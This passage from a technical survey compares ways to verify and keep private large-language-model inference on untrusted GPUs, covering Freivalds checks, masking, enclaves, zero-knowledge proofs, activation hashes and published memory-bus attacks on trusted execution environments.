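- **Soter** stops after a failed challenge and restarts its setup with new coins. This helps less than it seems to. An attacker who has found an old coin can divide the new masked weights by the old ones and calculate the new coin from the ratio.

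SecureInfer has no check that could fail. VeriAttn hides neither inputs nor weights, so its aborts mainly endanger the secret vectors used for checking.

### Rounding, changing masks and attention

Masks work best in exact arithmetic, because a random mask modulo p can cover the whole range of values and the enclave can remove it without error. However, modular arithmetic adds work for the GPU. When the enclave masks both inputs and weights, their products can reach 2⁴⁸, so in double precision the GPU can add only 32 of them before it has to reduce the sum modulo p.

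Real numbers have no such uniform mask. A mask must be large to hide a value's rough size, but a large mask destroys precision. Single-precision numbers near 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight of 0.001 keeps little more than one significant digit under a mask of about 1,000. TwinShield's softmax masks are also limited because the exponential of any number above about 88 overflows single precision.

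Rounding also means the check must again tolerate small errors, and removing a mask can magnify an error that passed the check. If a mask multiplies a column by 0.01, an accepted error of 0.001 becomes 0.1 when the enclave divides by 0.01 to remove the mask. The enclave would need a separate tolerance for each column, small enough that any accepted error is still acceptable after unmasking.

Changing the mask means computing a new Vs for the new V, just as a weight update requires a new Ws. Whoever prepares the new V has to process every weight anyway, so the extra work is manageable if masks change rarely. If they change with every request, most of the benefit of precomputing disappears.

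In exact arithmetic, the enclave can avoid recomputing Vs by unmasking the result and then checking it against Ws, which stays the same. In the example, it would unmask (44, 57) to get (19, 22) and compare (19, 22)·s with x·(Ws), both of which equal 277. The bound still holds because removing an invertible mask never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Someone must still prepare and deliver the new V.

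Attention is the hardest case. Chen and colleagues point out that existing masks suit single matrix products, but VeriAttn's GPU runs a chain of steps and returns only some of the intermediate results. They describe combining confidentiality with efficient verified attention as a challenge for future research.

The softmax step is hard to mask. If the enclave subtracts a different random r from each score, each exponential the GPU computes carries a different factor e⁻ʳ. The GPU then uses these exponentials as weights when it sums the value vectors, and the enclave cannot remove the separate factors from the finished sum. If the enclave uses the same r for a whole row, it can remove the common factor. But the GPU can then compute every difference between the scores in that row, and softmax depends only on those differences, so the mask hides almost nothing of value.

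TwinShield avoids the problem by returning data to the enclave between steps. VeriAttn gets much of its speed from removing exactly these transfers.

### Hiding weights from the client

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that it used a particular model without revealing the model to its customers. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, then proves that those weights produced the answer. Customers learn nothing else about the weights. But the machine that computes the answer and the proof needs the weights, so the proof doesn't help a company hide a model that it installs on a customer's hardware.

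zkLLM is also slow. Chen and colleagues found that it took roughly a hundred times as long as VeriAttn to produce both the first token and each later one. An enclave can hide the weights from a remote client with much less computation, by returning only the answer. Slalom does this when the server owns the model. Tramèr and Boneh list hiding the model from the client separately from hiding it from the server.

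Encryption does not automatically hide the weights from the machine doing the computation either. Gazelle, a 2018 homomorphic encryption system, hides the user's input from the server, but the server still has the model. In Tramèr and Boneh's comparison, Gazelle was at least 1,000 times slower than an enclave running the whole network.

When the weights are public, only the user's input needs hiding. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol for this case that needs no enclave. A client sends its work to two servers, which may both cheat but must not collude. Neither server learns anything about the client's queries, and the client verifies the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights.

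As with the sealed Vs, the owner prepares the posted information once, and the verifier never needs the full model. But anyone, including the servers, can read this information, so the check cannot depend on keeping it secret.

Gupta and colleagues report that their protocol is about 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, an earlier system for private inference that does not verify results. The servers do no more work than they would to run the original model. A client can use the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 179 MB of local storage, compared with 140 GB to run it locally. For an open model, the client does not need to trust enclave hardware, but must find two servers that will not share what they see.

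## Comparing the costs and choosing a check

A single matrix is enough to show how greatly the checks differ in the computation they require. In each layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the feed-forward module ends by multiplying a vector of 14,336 activations by a 14,336-by-4,096 weight matrix. For one token, this product takes 58.7 million multiplications.

### One matrix, every method

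Two precomputed Freivalds checks take 36,864 multiplications, two for each of the 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Computing the product takes about 1,600 times as many. Forming one challenge and its expected answer from ten stored pairs takes 184,320 multiplications. The enclave must then send the challenge to the GPU, which doubles the data on the bus and gives the GPU a second product to compute.

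Coded redundancy adds one product for every K inputs. In DarKnight's version with K = 3, the enclave does about 25,900 multiplications per input to make the extra combination and test the results. This version needs three inputs at once, but a model generating one reply supplies only one at a time, so the enclave has to combine requests from several users.

Saini and colleagues report that this matrix takes 224 MB with 32-bit integers, and that ten stored pairs take about 0.7 MB. The stored values for two Freivalds checks take 0.14 MB, also at four bytes per number. The memory column below excludes the activations being processed.

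| Method | Enclave multiplications | Extra GPU work | Enclave memory | Chance that one altered product passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute every product | 58.7 million | None | 224 MB | Zero |
| Recompute a random 10% | 5.9 million on average | None | 224 MB | 90% |
| Two Freivalds checks, fresh vectors | 117 million | None | 224 MB | At most 2⁻⁴⁰ |
| Two precomputed Freivalds checks | 36,864 | None | 0.14 MB | At most 2⁻⁴⁰ |
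| One challenge from ten stored pairs | 184,320 | One product | 0.7 MB | 50%, or 100% once the attacker recognises challenges |
| Same input to two GPUs | None, but 4,096 comparisons | One product | Almost none | 100% if the GPUs collude |
| Coded redundancy, K = 3 | About 25,900 | A third of a product | Almost none | 1 in 34 million, if one GPU is honest and its data stays private |

For a single token, checking with fresh vectors takes twice as much work as recomputing the product, so it makes sense only for batches. A challenge may add less delay than the table suggests, because a GPU generating one token spends most of its time reading weights and can read them once for both the real input and the challenge. This saves less time on a server that already runs large batches.

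The precomputed check saves even more on wider models. The same matrix in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 53,248 inputs and 16,384 outputs, and takes up 3.25 GB. Two precomputed checks use about 6,300 times fewer multiplications than the product and require storing about half a megabyte of values.

Checking the products for all 224 weight matrices in the layers of the 8-billion-parameter model takes 5.2 million multiplications per token with two precomputed Freivalds checks per matrix, or 26 million with one challenge per matrix. Computing the products themselves takes 7 billion. At the speed of Saini and colleagues' single-threaded enclave code, the Freivalds checks would take about 6.5 milliseconds per token, the challenges about 33 milliseconds and the products over 8 seconds. The Freivalds checks need about 10 MB of stored values. The challenges need about 100 MB, which is more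 than the usable memory of an early SGX processor.

These figures assume a prime large enough for the layer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a cryptographic proof system for language models, notes that a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can reach 2²⁹. By the same arithmetic, Slalom's prime, just under 2²⁴, is too small for a sum of 14,336 such products, but a 31-bit prime is large enough. A Freivalds check would not detect the overflow, because a result that wraps around is still correct modulo the prime.

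### The error bound for a whole reply

Each of the model's 32 layers has seven weight matrices, four in the attention module and three in the feed-forward module. Generating a token therefore takes 32 × 7 = 224 weight products, and a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 224,000. If each check has a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, the chance that any wrong product passes is at most

224,000 × 2⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 2 in 10 million. The final projection, which gives every candidate token a score, adds one more product per token and barely changes the result. The prompt adds only one check per matrix, however long it is, because each check covers all the rows in a batch.

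The bound is looser than necessary for an enclave that stops at the first rejection. Such an enclave accepts a false reply only if the attacker's first wrong product passes the check, which happens with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰. The larger bound applies to an enclave that continues after a rejection, for example by recomputing the rejected product.

Both figures cover only the exact weight products, not attention or sampling. An attacker who alters the attention results within the tolerance can make the reply wrong even if every later weight product is correct. With a short context, the enclave can prevent this by computing attention itself. After 1,000 tokens, attention takes about 262 million multiplications per new token, which is around 4% as many as the weight products take, and this rises to about 38% after 10,000 tokens.

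### Which check to use

| Situation | Suitable check | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights in integer arithmetic | Two precomputed Freivalds checks | The stored values must stay secret |
| Weights that change often | Freivalds checks with fresh vectors on large batches | Each version of the weights needs many inputs |
| Floating-point attention | Gaussian check for the weighted sums and product test for the exponentials | Errors within the tolerance pass |
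| Several independent GPUs | Coded redundancy, plus a stored Ws to test the weights | At least one GPU must be honest and keep its data private |
| Very small enclave | Precomputed Freivalds checks, one layer at a time | Values stored outside need protection against tampering and replay |

If the weights change, whether a fresh check is worthwhile depends on the batch size. With 512 inputs to the example matrix, two checks with fresh vectors take about 136 million multiplications, and computing the product takes about 220 times as many. If only a small part of the weights changes, as with a fine-tuning adapter, the enclave can update the stored Ws instead.

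The table omits hidden challenges because, for fixed weights, they take five times as much enclave work as two precomputed Freivalds checks and catch a single altered result at most half the time. They still make sense for a user who has no enclave and already hides the whole prompt cryptographically, which is the case sentinel tokens address.

In a very small enclave, storing the model's attention keys and values is usually a bigger problem than storing the check values. Saini and colleagues list ARM TrustZone, an enclave technology common in phones, as having 16 to 64 MB of protected memory. The 21 MB of check values for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model would fit in 64 MB, but with only 16 MB the enclave would have to load them one layer at a time. The keys and values take 128 KB per token at two bytes per number, so 64 MB would hold only about 500 tokens even if it held nothing else.

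### What the enclave must also protect

The enclave needs trustworthy copies of these keys and values. If it reads an altered key from ordinary memory, a check on the attention scores will pass, because the scores are correct for the altered key. Chen and colleagues keep a full copy in the enclave and treat the GPU's copy as a cache. An enclave without room for a full copy has to authenticate each block it stores outside, along with the block's position and version, so that the host cannot swap blocks or return an old one.

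At the start of each step, the model looks up the row that represents the latest token in a table of numbers. This lookup is not a matrix product, so a Freivalds check does not cover it. For Llama 3, the table has 128,256 rows and takes about 1 GB. An enclave that can't hold the table can keep one hash that commits to it, then verify each row with a chain of 17 further hashes.

The enclave also has to choose each token from the verified scores, using its own random numbers, and decide when the reply ends. Otherwise the host could choose a different plausible token or cut the reply short without altering any product the enclave checks. Some cryptographic proofs have this gap too. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve does not check sampling, and a truncated reply passes as a complete but shorter one.

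The check values must come from the promised model, so the user needs a commitment to the weights. This commitment should also cover the smaller parameters that the enclave itself uses, such as biases, normalisation weights and quantisation scales.

### After a rejection

In exact arithmetic, a rejection means the result is wrong or the check's own data is damaged. It does not show whether the cause was a fault or an attack. The enclave must discard the result and can then stop, recompute the product or try another GPU.

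Recomputing works well for occasional faults. The enclave reads the weights from ordinary memory, checks them against a hash and does the multiplication, which takes about 70 milliseconds for the example matrix on one thread. But an attacker can force the enclave to recompute every product, so it should stop after a set number of failures. Switching to another GPU helps if the first is faulty, but if the attacker controls the host, every GPU in that machine is equally suspect and the request should go to a different operator.

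Retries can also let an attacker influence the answer. Suppose the model answers "no" nine times in ten and "yes" once. If the enclave does not hide its data from the GPU, a host can see when the answer is about to be "no" and corrupt a product to force a retry. After about ten attempts on average, the user receives a "yes" that has passed every check. To prevent this, the enclave can fix the random seed for each request, so a retry makes the same random choices. Solberg's system derives the seed from a number supplied by the client.

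How often the enclave should replace its secret vectors depends on the check. With a Gaussian check, it must replace them immediately after a rejection. With two exact checks at Slalom's settings, it can keep them for about a million rejections before the attacker's chance of success reaches one in a million. Replacing the vectors for both exact checks across the whole 8-billion-parameter model takes 14 billion multiplications, or about 17 seconds on one thread at the speed Saini and colleagues measured.

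The enclave also needs a reliable count of rejections. If the host can restart it from an old saved state, the count returns to an earlier value and the attacker gets more attempts. The enclave can avoid this by drawing new vectors every time it starts. If it never had the weights and received its check values from the model's owner, it has to get a new set from the owner each time.

If the enclave verifies every step before using the result, a later rejection is no reason to doubt the tokens already released. The enclave should still tell the user that the reply is incomplete.

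### GPUs with a secure mode

Some recent GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100 and B200, have a secure mode that extends protection from the CPU's enclave to the GPU. The GPU attests to its hardware and firmware and exchanges encrypted data with the enclave. The entire model, including attention, can then run on the GPU, and the enclave no longer has to check each product.

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai measured the overhead on the B200 with Intel TDX in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. A well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its throughput, while one with standard software settings lost 30–40%. Part of the overhead is a fixed delay for each operation that involves the host, and this delay matters less with larger batches. The rest comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs. The GPU's computing speed and usable memory did not change. *Benchmarking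 Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work on the H100 that also found data transfer between CPU and GPU to be an important source of overhead.

With losses this small, speed is no reason to prefer an external check if a suitable GPU is available. Chen and colleagues argue that many operators don't have one, especially in edge clouds, where third parties supply mixed and often cheaper hardware. VeriAttn works with any GPU. An external check also catches errors that attestation misses, because a faulty GPU can run the right firmware, pass attestation, and still multiply incorrectly.

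In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) tried to get similar protection from an ordinary A100, which has no secure mode. An SGX enclave sends the GPU a program that computes a checksum of its own code, starting from an unpredictable number. The program uses as much of the GPU as possible, so a tampered version should give a wrong checksum or take noticeably longer. If the checksum is correct and arrives on time, the program checks the code that will do the real work and sets up an encryption key with the enclave. Unlike a Freivalds check, SAGE requires the user to trust the GPU's driver and runtime software, which run outside the enclave.

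### Proofs and activation hashes

A zero-knowledge proof does not require the user to trust any hardware, but zkLLM was about a hundred times slower than VeriAttn in Chen and colleagues' tests. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for one inference with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 2.4 seconds to verify it.

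Newer systems are much faster. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every token of a reply at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small, older model, and 86 for Gemma 3. It reaches 1,855 tokens a minute when the work is split across several machines. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve. According to Solberg, it processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100 when running a version of Llama 4 that uses 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Its proofs hide the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

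Solberg's Sable proves a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof covers the complete reply, including attention, sampling and the decision to stop. Solberg estimates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long per parameter and token. If that ratio held in Chen and colleagues' tests, the hundredfold gap between zkLLM and VeriAttn would shrink to about twofold with Sable. This is only a rough guide because the models and hardware differ so much.

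Proofs still need far more GPU time than Freivalds checks, which need no extra GPU computation. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as the GPU takes to compute it. Its integer version of the model also has 8.3% higher perplexity than the original, whereas Merbaum and colleagues report a loss of 0.2% or less for exact checking with non-linear steps outside the GPU. The proof is about 135 MB and is not zero-knowledge, so Solberg recommends it for public weights and for verifiers such as auditors.

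Activation hashes need much less work from the provider. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records a hash of the model's intermediate activations. The hash takes 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, or about 8 KB for a 1,000-token reply. A verifier with the same model repeats the computation and compares the hashes. Similar activations give similar hashes, so ordinary rounding differences do not cause a mismatch. Because the verifier already has the whole reply, it can process the tokens together, which is much faster than generating them one at a time.

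In Ong and colleagues' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and produced no false alarms, so it is a good way to catch a provider that serves a cheaper model. But it accepts approximate matches, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who makes small changes within the permitted range. The user also has to trust a verifier that has the weights and enough computing power to run them.

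### If the enclave's secrets leak

If a check vector leaks, the check's guarantee no longer holds, because an attacker who knows the vector can choose errors that cancel out in the check. Adding more vectors does not help if they leak too.

Physical attacks on enclave memory have become much cheaper and more capable. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with older DDR4 memory (Intel, 2025). TEE.fail extended passive eavesdropping to current DDR5 servers. It exploits memory encryption that always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address, which lets an observer match repeated values. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel cannot change this encryption on existing processors with a microcode update.

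The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop, which appeared in September 2026, as the first attack on DDR5 servers that changes what is in memory instead of only reading it. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, the attacker must already control the server's software but needs only one brief visit to install the device. A stronger, optional mode of TDX blocks the attack on a victim's memory, but an attacker can still make a rogue virtual machine pass attestation.

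The processor cannot verify that encrypted data in memory is the latest version. An attacker who can make an enclave read old data might also restore a check vector that the enclave had replaced or reset its count of rejections, so changing secrets after a failure does not reliably defend against this attack.

A secure-mode GPU does not remove the risk. Chuang and colleagues used keys extracted from a CPU to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads without enclave protection.

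In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because it considers physical attacks out of scope, as Intel does. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users verify that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors known to be in safe locations. Neither measure helps a company that installs its model on a customer's device, because the suspected attacker has the hardware.

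Some attacks need only software, not physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD's SEV-SNP (a counterpart to TDX) that lets a malicious host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. If the operator can carry out any of these attacks, a cryptographic proof or recomputation on a machine outside the operator's control protects better than a check in the operator's enclave.
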